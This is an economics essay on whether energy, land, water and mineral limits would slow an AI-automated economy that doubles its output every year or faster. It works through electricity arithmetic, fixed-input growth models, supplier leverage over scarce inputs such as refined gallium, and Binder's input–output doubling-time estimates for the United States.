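# Energy, land and mineral limits on one economy's superexponential expansion

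## The question: can one country's supplies keep up with its output?

Production needs energy, land, water and minerals. An economy growing by two or three percent a year, as rich economies do now, has decades to open the next mine or build the next power plant. Some researchers argue that if AI and robots could replace most human labour, one country's output might double every year or faster. Its need for inputs would rise with output, leaving it far less time to expand supply. The country could mine and generate more at home, or it could import. Imports might give foreign producers supplier leverage, the power to win concessions by threatening to withhold an input that the buyer cannot quickly replace.

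It is still unclear whether such a country would run short at all and, if it did, whether the countries trailing it or the owners of the scarce resource would gain.

### Why AI might speed up growth

Extra factories are useless without workers, and workers cannot be manufactured. This is why the United States consumes about four-fifths of what it produces and spends most of the rest replacing worn-out equipment. Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that AI able to do human cognitive work would remove this limit, because the same AI could control robots, which factories can build. In his example, a $30,000 robot works around the clock in place of a worker who costs $30 an hour, and pays for itself in six weeks.

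Binder then asks how fast an economy could copy itself. He uses input–output tables, the official accounts of what each industry buys from every other industry. Economists can use such tables to compute the von Neumann growth rate, which *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a technical post on the same calculation, defines as the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output. Binder estimates that physical output could double roughly every year with no new science. He assumes the AI has already arrived, and writes that current systems are not close to it.

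In superexponential growth, the growth rate itself rises, so each doubling takes less time than the last, whereas an economy that doubles every year is growing exponentially. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, describes a similar pattern over the last 10,000 years. Labour, capital and technology all increased as output rose, which raised output further. This feedback broke down when rising incomes stopped leading to more children. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) sets out how AI might restore it by letting a country turn output into labour again. If the first doubling took a year, the second six months, the third three months and so on, any number of doublings would fit within two years. No physical economy can keep doubling like that, so something must limit growth, and natural inputs are an obvious candidate.

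Most economists expect far less growth. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 69 economists, along with AI specialists, practised forecasters and members of the public, conducted between October 2025 and February 2026. The median forecast in every group was annual growth of 2.5%, which doubles output in about 28 years. Economists gave a 14% chance to a "rapid" scenario in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Their median growth forecast in that scenario was 3.5%, a doubling in about 20 years. Even at 7% a year, the top of their 80% range for 2050, output would take about ten years to double.

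The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the same survey, lists among their reasons slow adoption, ageing populations and the lack of precedent for sustained double-digit growth in a developed economy. Some economists also pointed to limits on energy and chips, and to the years it takes to build power plants, data centres and robotic factories.

The estimates of 3.5% and 100% a year differ partly because the economists and Binder address different questions. The economists forecast what they expect to happen, allowing for regulation and slow adoption, while Binder calculates what production methods would permit if firms and governments let it happen. But part of the gap is real disagreement that better forecasts of AI would not resolve. Karger and colleagues found that experts differ about the long run mainly because they disagree about what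 highly capable AI would do to an economy, and less because they disagree about how soon it will come.

### The arithmetic of doubling

The doubling time is how long output, or the stock of machines, takes to double. Three doublings multiply a quantity by eight, and ten multiply it by about a thousand.

Whether supplies keep up also determines how much one economy's lead over another matters. A lead can be measured in years or as a ratio of output. At 2.5% annual growth, a country two years behind an otherwise identical one produces about 5% less. If output doubles every year, it produces only a quarter as much, as Binder points out. A shortage that slowed both economies could therefore shrink the ratio without changing the lead in years.

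Electricity shows the scale. Peterson (2026), in *U.S. electricity generation in 2025 hit a record, again*, puts American generation at about 4,430 terawatt-hours (TWh, each a billion kilowatt-hours), up 2.8% on the year before. Small solar installations, mostly on rooftops, added about 93 TWh more, according to the EIA's *Electricity generation, capacity, and sales in the United States* (the EIA is the US Energy Information Administration, which also published Peterson's brief). For China, the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026) gives 10,575 TWh, up 4.8%. The American total leaves out the power that plants use themselves, so the comparison is a rough one. If electricity rose in step with output, the two countries would need:

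| Electricity per year (TWh) | 2025 | After 1 doubling | After 3 doublings | After 10 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4,430 | 8,860 | 35,440 | 4.5 million |
| China | 10,575 | 21,150 | 84,600 | 10.8 million |

If the United States doubled its electricity generation once, it would still generate less than China does today. Three doublings would take it to more than twice what the two countries now generate together, and ten doublings to about 300 times that combined amount.

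Expanding electricity generation fast enough is the harder part. American plants generated about 120 TWh more in 2025 than in 2024. To double their output within a year, they would have had to add 4,430 TWh, about 37 times as much. China added about 480 TWh and would have needed 22 times that. At 2025 growth rates, generation doubles in about 25 years in the United States and about 15 in China. American growth has since picked up. The EIA's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026) shows generation in August 2026 at 6.8% above August 2025, although weather can shift a single month's figure.

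Electricity generation does not have to rise in step with economic output. American generation was nearly flat from the mid-2000s to the early 2020s while the economy grew. But in China, which has a much larger industrial sector, the economy grew 5.0% in 2025 and electricity output grew 4.8%. An automated economy at full speed would resemble China more than the recent United States, since on Binder's account it would mostly make machinery, materials, energy and factories. The table's figures are a fair first guess for such an economy, though better machines could lower them.

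### Ceiling, rising cost and delay

A supply can limit growth because no more of it exists, because each additional unit costs more, or because it takes time to build. People who argue about scarcity often have different kinds of limit in mind.

Land is the clearest limit. It is a fixed input, meaning that production needs it but investment cannot increase its supply. Sunlight is also a fixed input. Crawford notes in *Predictions of resource scarcity have a fundamental flaw* that the sunlight reaching the Earth is almost ten thousand times present human energy use. Energy use would reach that level after about thirteen doublings, and one country has only the sunlight that falls on its own territory.

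Nobody knows exactly where the limit on minerals lies. Reserves are what miners can extract profitably today; resources also include known or likely deposits that they cannot yet extract at a profit. Crawford criticizes past forecasts of shortage for treating reserves as all there was, when reserves grow with exploration, better technology and higher prices. He cites estimates that deposits of iron, copper, aluminium, nickel and lithium are almost a hundred times current annual use or more.

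At constant use that is about a century's supply. If use doubled every year it would last less than seven years, because total use over seven years would be 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 + 64 = 127 times today's annual use. A deposit worth a thousand years of current use, as Crawford reports for phosphate and potash, would last about ten years. For a single country that starts with a quarter of world consumption, the same supply would last roughly two years longer. Recycling helps little while growth lasts, since the scrap from machines built ten years earlier would cover about a thousandth of what builders need now. Binder writes that there are enough minerals for economies far larger than today's, and that only oil would run short, with the cheap reserves gone once the economy had grown severalfold. Even if both claims are true, the economy may reach that far larger size within a few years.

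Rising costs limit growth more gradually. Miners use up the good deposits before moving to worse ones. Crawford gives the example of copper, whose best ores held 12% metal or more in the 18th century and less than 1% by the end of the 20th. Miners now move about 16 times as much rock for each tonne of copper as in 1900, yet the price has stayed mostly flat because extraction has become about 16 times more efficient. That gain took four doublings over about a century, while an economy that doubled every year would go through four doublings in four years. AI might speed up mining technology too, but we can't tell by how much from the copper record.

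How much a rising cost hurts depends on the resource share, the part of total income paid to the owners of natural inputs. Binder observes that mining is only about 1% of output. If its costs rose tenfold and nothing else changed, the same goods would take only about 9% more effort to produce. But the 1% figure reflects today's plentiful supply. The effect of scarcity depends on the elasticity of substitution, meaning how easily producers can replace an input with another when its relative price rises. If the elasticity is near zero, they can hardly replace the input, and a small share can become a large one as the price climbs.

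When the surveyed economists wrote about power plants and data centres, they had in mind the limit that construction delays put on growth. The coal, copper or sunlight is available, but the mine or plant needed to use it takes time to build. These delays matter more when growth is fast. If a power plant takes four years to build and the economy doubles every year, the economy will be sixteen times its current size when the plant opens, so investors would have to order sixteen times the capacity they need today. Binder includes construction lags in his calculation and still gets a doubling time well under two years.

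The growth of power sources also depends on their energy payback time, which is how long a source must run to produce the energy used to build it. A power system that had to build itself from its own output could not double every year if its payback time were several years. Some supplies already grow quickly. China generated 39.8% more solar electricity in 2025 than in 2024, a rate that doubles output in about two years, though solar still made up only 11% of the country's electricity.

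A supply limit can permanently stop growth, temporarily slow it by raising costs, or delay it. In a race, a delay may be enough to change the outcome.

### Deposits and refineries

A country can have plenty of a material underground and still depend on others for it, because ore must be refined before industry can use it. Van de Graaf (2025), in *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race*, reports that China controls 80 to 90% of the world's refining of silicon, gallium and rare earths (a group of metals used in products such as strong magnets). Silicon is one of the most common elements in the Earth's crust, so geology cannot explain China's share of its refining, which comes from Chinese firms building refineries when others did not.

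A country's net import reliance, the share of its use of a material that imports must cover, can therefore be high for reasons unrelated to its geology. A new refinery can lower it, so a lack of refining capacity is a temporary limit.

The supply of by-product metals is harder to expand. Producers obtain these metals only while mining or refining others, so their supply does not follow their own prices. Gallium comes mostly from refining bauxite, the ore of aluminium. When gallium's price rises, aluminium producers have little reason to process more bauxite, because gallium is a tiny part of what they sell. Van de Graaf cites an estimate that data centres could account for more than a tenth of gallium demand by 2030.

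A supplier has leverage until the buyer can build a replacement or find a substitute, and a cut-off during that time does more harm to a faster-growing economy. Real cut-offs are rarely complete enough to halt all growth, but suppose one did so for two years. An economy growing at 2.5% a year would end up about 5% smaller than it would otherwise have been, and one doubling every year would end up 75% smaller.

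### Who gains from a shortage

On one view, scarcity slows the leading economy and lets the others catch up. The fastest-growing economy is the first to run into poor ores, a crowded grid and a shortage of good sites, which make each further doubling more expensive. It also has to trade. Forethought, in an essay on whether a leader could outgrow everyone else, concedes that no country can make everything it needs, and that raw materials, factories and workers are spread around the world. A leader in AI would want to use German factories and foreign mines, and would share much of its technology in doing so.

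The other view is that a shortage moves the advantage to whoever owns the scarce input. Van de Graaf suggests something similar when he describes the contest over algorithms as increasingly one over energy, land, water, chips and minerals. The owner might be a rival, which could then hold the leader back, or a small country with little AI of its own, which could charge a high price. It might also be the leader, in which case scarcity would widen the lead because the followers would have to buy from it.

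These views may be compatible. A copper shortage could slow every country alike, while control of refined gallium could give one country an advantage. The outcome depends largely on how quickly buyers can find a replacement and whether the supplier is willing to sell.

Similar worries date back to at least 1865, when the English economist William Stanley Jevons warned in *The Coal Question* that Britain would run out of coal and lose its dominance in the world economy. As Crawford recounts, Jevons did not think other fuels, imports or efficiency could prevent this, and he thought efficiency tended to raise total fuel use. Oil later became an even greater resource than coal. British coal output did peak and decline, but as part of a shift to oil and gas, and Britain was a net exporter of energy in the 1980s and 1990s. It had lost its economic lead long before, while it still had coal in the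 ground.

The American version of the question concerned foreign suppliers. During the Korean War, President Truman set up a commission on materials policy, chaired by William Paley, the head of the broadcaster CBS. Its 1952 report, *Resources for Freedom*, predicted that the United States would rely more and more on imported raw materials, and it recommended buying them wherever they were cheapest rather than trying to be self-sufficient. Imports did grow, especially of oil, and no general shortage followed. But in 1973, Arab oil producers embargoed the United States over its support for Israel.

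## Growth theory: what a fixed input does to accelerating growth and to a lead

The 1973 embargo hit an economy growing at an ordinary pace. To work out what a shortage would do to a much faster-growing economy and its lead over rivals, economists model growth using equations that relate output to machines, technology and natural inputs. The simplest version has no natural inputs.

### Why the larger economy pulls away

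Forethought gives every country the same equation for output and lets only their starting sizes differ:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k·Y₀·t)

Y₀ is output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. The curve is a hyperbola, so economists call this growth hyperbolic. The economy grows at the rate k·Y, where Y is current output, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate. In exponential growth, the rate doesn't depend on size. If the American economy is eight times the British one and both grow at the same constant rate, it stays eight times as large.

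Suppose two countries follow the same formula, in which the growth rate is proportional to output. They start with outputs of 2 and 1, and the larger takes a year to double. By then the larger produces 4 and the smaller 1.33, so the ratio has risen from 2 to 3. Six months later it is 5, and three months after that it is 9. No physical economy could keep doubling in ever-shorter times, so the formula must stop applying before the second year ends.

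The smaller country needs two years to reach an output of 2, where the larger one began, and would then follow the same path, always two years behind. The ratio of their outputs increases only because growth is accelerating, so anything that stops the acceleration also stops the increase.

Forethought assumes here that countries neither trade nor copy each other's technology. The equation also has no land, energy or ore in it.

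### Adding an input that cannot grow

The following model puts standard parts together for illustration. Let K stand for all of a country's machines, robots and computers, which AI runs without human labour, and R for a fixed input such as land. Output is

Y = A · K^(1−ρ) · R^ρ

The exponent ρ (rho) is the weight of the fixed input. At ρ = 0.10, doubling R alone raises output by 7%. Economists call this form Cobb–Douglas. Its elasticity of substitution is one, so in competitive markets, as R becomes scarcer relative to machines, its price rises just enough to keep its share of income constant at ρ.

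A is productivity. It rises with scale, because a country with more machines does more research and learns more from production, so let A = K^φ. The exponent φ (phi) measures how strongly scale feeds back into productivity. If the country invests a share s of its output in new machines, and machines do not wear out, then

growth rate of K = s · R^ρ · K^(φ−ρ)

Each new machine makes the others slightly more productive, through φ, and leaves each of them slightly less land to work with, through ρ.

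If φ is larger than ρ, the first effect is stronger and growth accelerates as machines accumulate. Between two isolated countries with equal land, the one with more machines grows faster and its lead widens, as in Forethought's equation. If their land differs, the country whose machines multiply faster at the start ends up with a widening lead, and this could be the smaller economy if it has enough land.

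If φ equals ρ, K drops out of the growth rate, leaving the constant s·R^ρ. Growth is then exponential, at a rate that depends on the country's land. If two countries have equal land, the starting lead stays exactly the same. If one has twice as much land, its growth rate is about 7% higher at ρ = 0.10. If the economy with less land doubled every year, the other would gain about 5% a year on it.

If φ is smaller than ρ, growth slows as the machines pile up. The equation then has the solution

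K^(ρ−φ) = K₀^(ρ−φ) + (ρ − φ) · s · R^ρ · t

The starting stock K₀ appears only in the first term, which does not grow, while the second term grows with time and eventually dwarfs it. The starting lead therefore stops mattering. For countries with endowments R₁ and R₂, the ratio of outputs tends to

(R₁/R₂)^(ρ/(ρ−φ))

If machines do wear out, growth eventually stops altogether, but the final ratio is the same.

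### A tenfold lead and half the land

If ρ = 0.10 and φ = 0.05, the exponent ρ/(ρ − φ) is 2, so a country with twice the other's land ends up ahead by a ratio of 4 to 1. These values make the arithmetic easy, but no study has estimated them. Without any feedback from scale to productivity, the final ratio would be 2 to 1. The feedback magnifies the difference because the country with more land ends up with more machines, and so with better technology.

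Suppose the country with less land starts with ten times the other's output, and its machines initially multiply at a rate that would double them in a year.

| Year | Leader's output (start = 1) | Leader's output divided by follower's |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 10 | 285 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 22,000 | 2.0 |
| 43 to 44 | about 40 million | 1.0 |
| Long run | | 0.25 |

Scarcity narrows the lead from the first year, but the follower does not overtake until the leader's output has risen about 40-million-fold, which is impossible for any economy on Earth. By Crawford's figure, world energy use could rise nearly 10,000-fold before it equaled all the sunlight reaching the planet. The leader's output grows by more than that multiple after about eighteen years, when it is still 2.2 times the follower's.

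The pace depends on the difference between ρ and φ. On a logarithmic scale, about half the distance between the starting ratio and the final one closes every 1/(ρ − φ) doublings of output, or every twenty doublings here. If φ were instead above ρ, at 0.15, the machine stock would have to double twenty times for the growth rate to double once. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, write the general equation for hyperbolic growth as dY/dt proportional to Y^c, with c above one. Forethought's curve has c = 2, while ρ = 0.10 and φ = 0.15 give a c of about 1.05. Both economies are superexponential, but in the second a lead widens very slowly at first.

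### When machines cannot replace the resource

In the Cobb–Douglas form, a country can always get more out of the same land by adding machines. Some inputs may not work that way. No number of extra robots will make a motor that contains no metal. To allow for this, economists use a form in which they can set the elasticity of substitution, σ, to any value:

Y = [0.95 · M^θ + 0.05 · R^θ]^(1/θ), where θ = (σ − 1)/σ

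M is the machine stock multiplied by its productivity. The weights give the resource a 5% share of income when M, R and Y all start at 1. If σ is below one, θ is negative, and M^θ shrinks towards zero as machines multiply. Output then approaches 0.05^(1/θ) · R, a ceiling proportional to the fixed input. The resource owner's share of income is 0.05 · (R/Y)^θ, which rises to 100% at the ceiling. In their review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025), Trammell and Korinek report the same result from earlier work by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz.

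The height of the ceiling is extremely sensitive to the elasticity:

| Elasticity σ | Output at the ceiling (start = 1) | Output when owners receive a third of income |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 6.7 |
| 0.8 | 160,000 | about 2,000 |

An economy with σ = 0.5 reaches the ceiling after just over four doublings, while one with σ = 0.8 could double seventeen times before reaching it, which is more than the planet's sunlight would allow.

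Two isolated countries with endowments of 2 to 1 end up with outputs of 2 to 1, and a starting lead only affects which one reaches its ceiling first. When the elasticity of substitution σ is 0.5, the leader with half the land and ten times the output loses its lead in about eight years, after its own output has risen fourteenfold. In the Cobb–Douglas case, losing the lead takes more than four decades and a 40-million-fold rise in output. So whether scarcity can close a large lead within a plausible number of doublings depends much more on the elasticity than on the resource's present share of income.

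Technology can raise the ceiling on output if it makes each unit of the resource go further, for example through a motor that needs half the copper. Trammell and Korinek show that output then grows only as fast as resource-saving technology improves. If the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough, growth eventually slows even when machines do all the production and research.

### What the owner of the resource earns

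Suppose instead that the leader has the machines but no land or ore, and buys what it needs from a country that has nothing else. In the Cobb–Douglas case, under competition, the exporter receives a share ρ of the leader's output. At ρ = 0.10, the leader pays 10 when it produces 100, and 20 for the same quantity of land and ore when it produces 200. While it keeps buying, its income after this payment cannot exceed nine times the exporter's, however much its output grows.

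Trade also changes the contest between two industrial countries, because a country that can import is no longer limited by its own endowment. At a single world price, the resource goes to the producers who can pay for it, and as long as φ is above zero, the country with more machines gets more output from each machine. It can outbid the follower even when φ is smaller than ρ, so production can concentrate in the leading country while part of the income flows to resource owners abroad. The limit still applies to the two countries together, because the total amount of R is fixed.

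With an elasticity below one, the exporter does far better. At σ = 0.5 and a starting share of 5%, it receives half the buyer's output once that output has risen tenfold, and 95% once it has risen nineteenfold. Growth would probably stop well before then, since investors have little reason to build machines that add almost nothing to output.

A seller with no competitors might also earn more by selling less. Suppose it halves its supply when its share of income is 5%. In the Cobb–Douglas case, the buyer's output and the seller's revenue both fall by 3.4%. At σ = 0.5, the buyer's output falls by 4.8%, while the seller's revenue rises by about 80% because the price more than triples. Cutting supply is profitable in itself only when the elasticity is below one. Otherwise the seller loses revenue to hurt its customer, which governments sometimes choose to do. Buyers usually find substitutes over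 time, so the gain from a cut tends to shrink.

These rents go to whoever owns the deposit, who may live elsewhere. If the leader's firms had bought the foreign mines before the boom, much of the money would come back to them.

### The values economists use

Davidson adds land to a range of growth models with an exponent of 0.1, which he treats as cautious. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share of income below 5%, with no appreciable upward trend. Land mattered more in farming societies. Michael Kremer, whose model of population and technology Davidson discusses, used sharecropping contracts to arrive at a high estimate of one third for land's share.

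Estimates of φ usually start from work by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that each further gain in productivity takes more research than the last, and that research productivity in the United States halves about every 13 years. Erdil and Besiroglu derive from the same data a figure of about 0.32 for the whole American economy, meaning that a sustained 1% increase in research input eventually raises productivity by about 0.32%. If machines do the research, this is roughly the φ of the model above. Growth then accelerates as long as ρ is below 0.32. This is equivalent to Erdil and Besiroglu's condition that the inputs an economy can accumulate have a combined exponent above 0.68.

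Davidson's more cautious reading of the same data lowers the permitted weight of land to 0.25. Trammell and Korinek cite research suggesting that the average researcher has become less able as the profession has grown, and that correcting for this raises the figure to about 0.6. AI developers could avoid that decline by copying their best system. For semiconductors alone, the figure might be as high as 5, assuming that chip research owes nothing to progress in other industries.

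All of these values are well above a resource weight of 0.05 or 0.10. On the published numbers, a country whose machines could do all production and research would have accelerating growth, at least at first. The combination ρ = 0.10 and φ = 0.05 would require research to yield far less than it has in the past.

In some models, productivity improves at a steady rate regardless of scale, so φ is zero. A fixed input then rules out permanent acceleration but still allows very fast growth. In Trammell and Korinek's version, the growth rate settles at the rate of productivity improvement divided by the resource share. Productivity gains of 1% a year produce growth of about 1.5% when capital receives a third of income, as it does now, and about 20% when machines have replaced labour and land receives 5%. Davidson uses a land exponent of 0.1 and technology that improves only machines, and gets growth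 nine times the rate of improvement. He also reports a calculation that the economist Robin Hanson published in 2001, which includes land and assumes computers keep getting cheaper at their historical pace. In that calculation, full automation raised growth from 4.3% to 45% a year. In models like these, if isolated countries have the same technology, the ratio of their outputs converges to the ratio of their endowments, though slowly. At a land share of 5%, half the logarithmic gap closes in about twenty doublings of output.

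William Nordhaus's 2021 paper on whether an economic singularity is approaching uses a model with no fixed input. In Davidson's account of the model, output depends on labour and on capital whose productivity keeps improving, and growth accelerates without limit once capital can substitute easily enough for labour. Nordhaus looked for early signs of this acceleration in American data on productivity, wages and capital. Five of his seven tests showed no movement towards it, and the other two showed movement too slow to reach it before about 2100. Trammell and Korinek say that updating the analysis to 2025 does not change the conclusion. The tests, which concern the replacement of labour, show that the economy is not yet growing in the way that would make a fixed input bind sooner, but they don't measure how tightly it would bind.

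Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that sunlight supplies about a thousand times the energy people use. Trammell and Korinek give more than 5,000 times, and Crawford gives nearly 10,000. These estimates differ by a factor of nine, but they amount to ten, twelve and thirteen doublings of energy use. Land is a tighter limit. Built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, which leaves room for about six doublings of output if construction spreads in step with it.

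From this, Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that world output could grow about a hundredfold even with no gains in efficiency, and that fixed inputs are unlikely to prevent growth of 30% a year. For the second conclusion, they start with the historical record. Growth has accelerated about thirtyfold since the first farming societies, and they count one new bottleneck in that time, the slow growth of population. Treating that as a rate gives a 40% chance that another bottleneck appears before growth speeds up tenfold. They then lower this estimate because there seems to be ample physical room for expansion and the threshold of 0.68 looks easy to pass.

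The argument works better for the question they ask than for a contest between countries. At 30% a year, a hundredfold expansion takes about 17 years, which is long enough to count as explosive growth. An economy that doubled every year would expand a hundredfold in less than seven. Their figures are also for the whole Earth, and one country would have less room to expand.

### Objections and replies

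The most familiar objection to accelerating growth is about tasks, but the mathematics is the same as for the ceiling above. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modelled an economy in which every task is essential and some are hard to automate. The tasks that improve slowly limit output, however productive the others become. Davidson replies that firms might reorganise their work to avoid such tasks, or that AI might eventually do all of them. Erdil and Besiroglu add that even partial automation could raise output greatly. If 10% of tasks remain for people and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, output still rises a hundredfold before it stalls.

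That reply is weaker for natural inputs. The hundredfold figure assumes that workers move from the automated tasks to the remaining ones, so that each of those gets ten times as much labour. If the remaining 10% depended on an input that was already fully in use, no more of it could be moved in, and the same formula would give only a tenfold rise. A resource bottleneck can therefore limit output sooner than a labour bottleneck of the same apparent size.

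The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) responds directly to Davidson and to Erdil and Besiroglu. It first objects that their models balance on a knife edge. If the combined exponent on everything an economy can accumulate is slightly above one, output accelerates towards infinity, and if it is slightly below, growth fades. Erdil and Besiroglu's threshold of 0.68 is meant to answer this objection, since improving technology makes up for the missing 0.32. The foundation does not accept that the 0.32 would last, because it expects the return on research to drift towards zero without a major breakthrough. In the notation above, φ would start above ρ and later fall below it, and a country's early lead would then begin to shrink.

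Bloom's figure for φ already reflects ideas becoming harder to find, as Davidson points out, so past decline alone is not a reason to expect φ to fall further. It would have to shrink to less than a sixth of its measured value to drop below a resource share of 5%. That could happen if the stock of useful inventions is limited, a possibility Trammell and Korinek mention in passing. Neither side offers a way to tell how close the limit is.

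The second complaint is that φ could be large for particular industries but small for a whole country. A pizzeria may become more efficient as it grows, but customers tire of pizza and switch to hamburgers, and what the pizzeria learned is of limited use to the hamburger shop. Crowding has a similar effect on cities, because their land is fixed. Davidson's evidence on the point comes from Kremer, who compared five regions that had been cut off from one another since about 10,000 years ago: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. By 1500 their technology ranked in the same order as their initial populations. This is close to the isolated-country model, in which land supports people and people produce ideas, but there are only five observations, and Davidson allows that Eurasia may have had better plants and animals to domesticate.

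The foundation also notes that incomes in different countries have tended to converge, whereas a model in which larger economies grow faster implies that they should diverge. Davidson answers that countries share ideas, so Belgium's growth does not depend mainly on Belgian inventions. This reconciles the growth model with convergence but weakens the case for a permanent lead. If both countries in the example used the same technology, the one with more land per machine would grow faster. That would be the follower, so the ratio of outputs would move towards the ratio of endowments even when φ exceeded ρ. How much technology would actually spread depends on policy as well as economics.

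Its last objection is that demand may not keep up with output. Rich people have limited time to enjoy what they buy, and an economy that built only machines to build more machines would end in a glut. Erdil and Besiroglu note that raising everyone in a country to the living standard of its richest residents would multiply output many times over, so demand has plenty of room to grow. Trammell and Korinek describe models in which the stock of machines keeps multiplying even though people's consumption lags behind. For a government that wants factories or weapons, that stock may be what matters, and the fixed input limits it whether or not consumers are satisfied.

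### What the equations leave open

We can infer ρ from the measured resource share only if the elasticity of substitution is one. Trammell and Korinek cite estimates that the elasticity between energy and other inputs is well below one over short periods and substantially higher over long ones. They infer that resources have remained a small part of income because resource-saving technology has kept up with growth. Inventors have 28 years to develop such technology for each doubling of an economy growing at 2.5% a year, but they would have only one if the economy doubled every year. The 5% share reflects how easily past economies adapted at their own pace, and it could rise quickly if growth were faster than adaptation.

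In Trammell and Korinek's analysis, growth keeps accelerating until the resource share of income has risen far enough to reverse the condition for acceleration. If φ is about a third, this happens when resource owners receive roughly a third of income, up from less than 5% now. In the ceiling model, output has less than doubled by then if σ is 0.25, but has doubled about three times if σ is 0.5 and eleven times if σ is 0.8. Economists could watch resource prices and incomes for signs that acceleration was about to end, though they would have little warning if the elasticity σ were low.

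The value of φ is harder to estimate in advance. Existing estimates are based on human researchers who read each other's papers and work in countries that trade with each other. Automated research might do better, since AI systems can share knowledge more easily than people can, or it might be held up by the need for experiments and production experience. Trammell and Korinek consider both possibilities without choosing between them.

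Theory shows how many doublings a lead takes to shrink or widen, but not how many years each doubling takes. Erdil and Besiroglu find that delays in building capital would prevent explosive growth only if investment adjusted much more slowly than the economy grew. They cite China, which sustained growth of about 10% a year and came near 15% in single years. The Foundation for American Innovation replies that China was catching up from a low base. Estimating how fast an automated economy could build its own machines requires data on what factories, mines and power plants use up in making more of themselves.

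## Input–output calculations: how fast an automated economy could reproduce itself

Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, uses government records of what American industries buy and own to estimate how long each doubling of an economy without workers would take. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and Binder reports that he came within a couple of percentage points. That projection was for an economy that depended on workers, unlike the one Binder considers.

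### From purchases to a growth rate

The calculation in *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses three tables. The input table, A, lists how many dollars of each good, such as steel, an industry uses up to make one dollar of output. The capital table, B, lists how many dollars of machines, vehicles and buildings the industry must own per dollar of yearly output. The depreciation table, D, gives the yearly cost of replacing equipment that wears out. Machinery typically loses 10–20% of its value a year and buildings 2–4%.

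Whatever the economy makes in a year gets used up in production, replaces worn-out equipment, adds to the stock of equipment, or goes to households and foreign buyers. If x is the list of industry outputs, this gives the material balance:

x = A·x + D·x + B·(yearly increase in x) + consumption + exports

To find the fastest possible growth, Binder sets consumption and exports to zero. He then looks for a mixture of industries that can all grow at one rate, g, without any of them running short of another's products. The yearly increase in x is then g·x, and the equation rearranges to

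T·x = (1/g)·x, where T = (I − A − D)⁻¹·B

I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list unchanged. Each entry of T is the total amount of one good needed to equip another industry to make one more dollar of output a year, including what suppliers and their suppliers use. If multiplying a list by T only scales it, the list is an eigenvector and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. The von Neumann growth rate is one divided by T's largest eigenvalue. A theorem guarantees that the corresponding mixture of industries has no negative outputs, so a real economy could have it.

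### An economy of power plants and machinery makers

Imagine an economy with two industries and the following recipes:

| For each $1 of annual output | Power | Machinery |
|---|---|---|
| Power used up | $0 | $0.20 |
| Machinery used up, including replacements | $0.25 | $0.45 |
| Machinery owned | $4.00 | $0.50 |

If machinery makers produce $100 of machinery a year, they use $20 of power. Upkeep takes $5 of that machinery in the power plants and $45 in the machinery works, which leaves $50 for new equipment. The existing equipment is worth $130, of which $80 is in power plants, so the economy can grow at a rate of 50/130, or 0.385 a year. Binder's rates compound continuously, so the doubling time is 0.69 divided by 0.385, or 1.8 years.

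The matrix gives the same answer. T has the rows (1.6, 0.2) and (8, 1), its largest eigenvalue is 2.6, and 1/2.6 is 0.385.

If households took half of the $50, the doubling time would be 3.6 years. If they took none of it, but new equipment needed six months to start working, the doubling time would be 2.1 years. The economy would grow during those six months, so each new machine would be a smaller addition to it.

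The starting mixture also matters, because an economy built around consumers can expand its machinery quickly but its power only slowly. Suppose the economy makes $20 of each product, households use most of the power, and $6 of machinery is left after upkeep. Investing that $6 in machinery works raises their output by 60% within a year, while investing it in power plants raises power output by only 7.5%.

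This example has no land or ore, and investment can expand every input in Binder's tables. Scale also doesn't affect productivity, so his economy grows exponentially. Two countries with the same recipes and mix of industries would keep their starting ratio of output unless one saved more. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives the example of two countries that start equal and could each grow at 0.80 a year. If one reinvests everything and the other only half, the first produces about twice as much after two years.

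### Results for the United States

The American tables cover 398 industries and date from 2017, the latest year available at that level of detail. Binder first treats labour as free. He then adds the cost of robots, at $30,000 each, and of the computing hardware that would replace human thought, and makes further deductions for costlier mining, construction delays and consumption.

| Doubling time in years, after each added deduction | Factories keep present hours | Round the clock, with normal stoppages | Every hour of the week |
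|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| Mining needs twice the equipment | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Construction delays | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Consumption | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the second and third columns. The makeup of its output would be very different from America's today, with machinery rising from 1.1% of output to 17% and construction from under 5% to almost 20%.

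The cost of computing is uncertain. Binder assumes that a server costing $425,000, including its share of the data centre, replaces about 130 workers. He bases this on an estimate of the human brain's computing power that has a plausible range of four orders of magnitude. If robots cost ten times as much and replacing a worker took ten times as much computing, the doubling time in the second column would rise from 0.9 to 1.5 years. In a later essay, he says that a tenfold increase in these costs would not significantly affect growth, which is hard to reconcile with that rise.

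Binder models depletion by raising the amount of equipment that miners and drillers need per unit of output. With robots and computing included and factories running round the clock, the economy grows at a rate of 0.79 per year. The rate falls to 0.50 if all extraction needs five times as much equipment, and to 0.32 if it needs ten times as much. Most of the fall comes from oil and gas. If copper, nickel, lead and zinc mining alone needed twenty times as much equipment, the rate would still be 0.75. The method can represent rising extraction costs, but not a metal that nobody can supply at any price.

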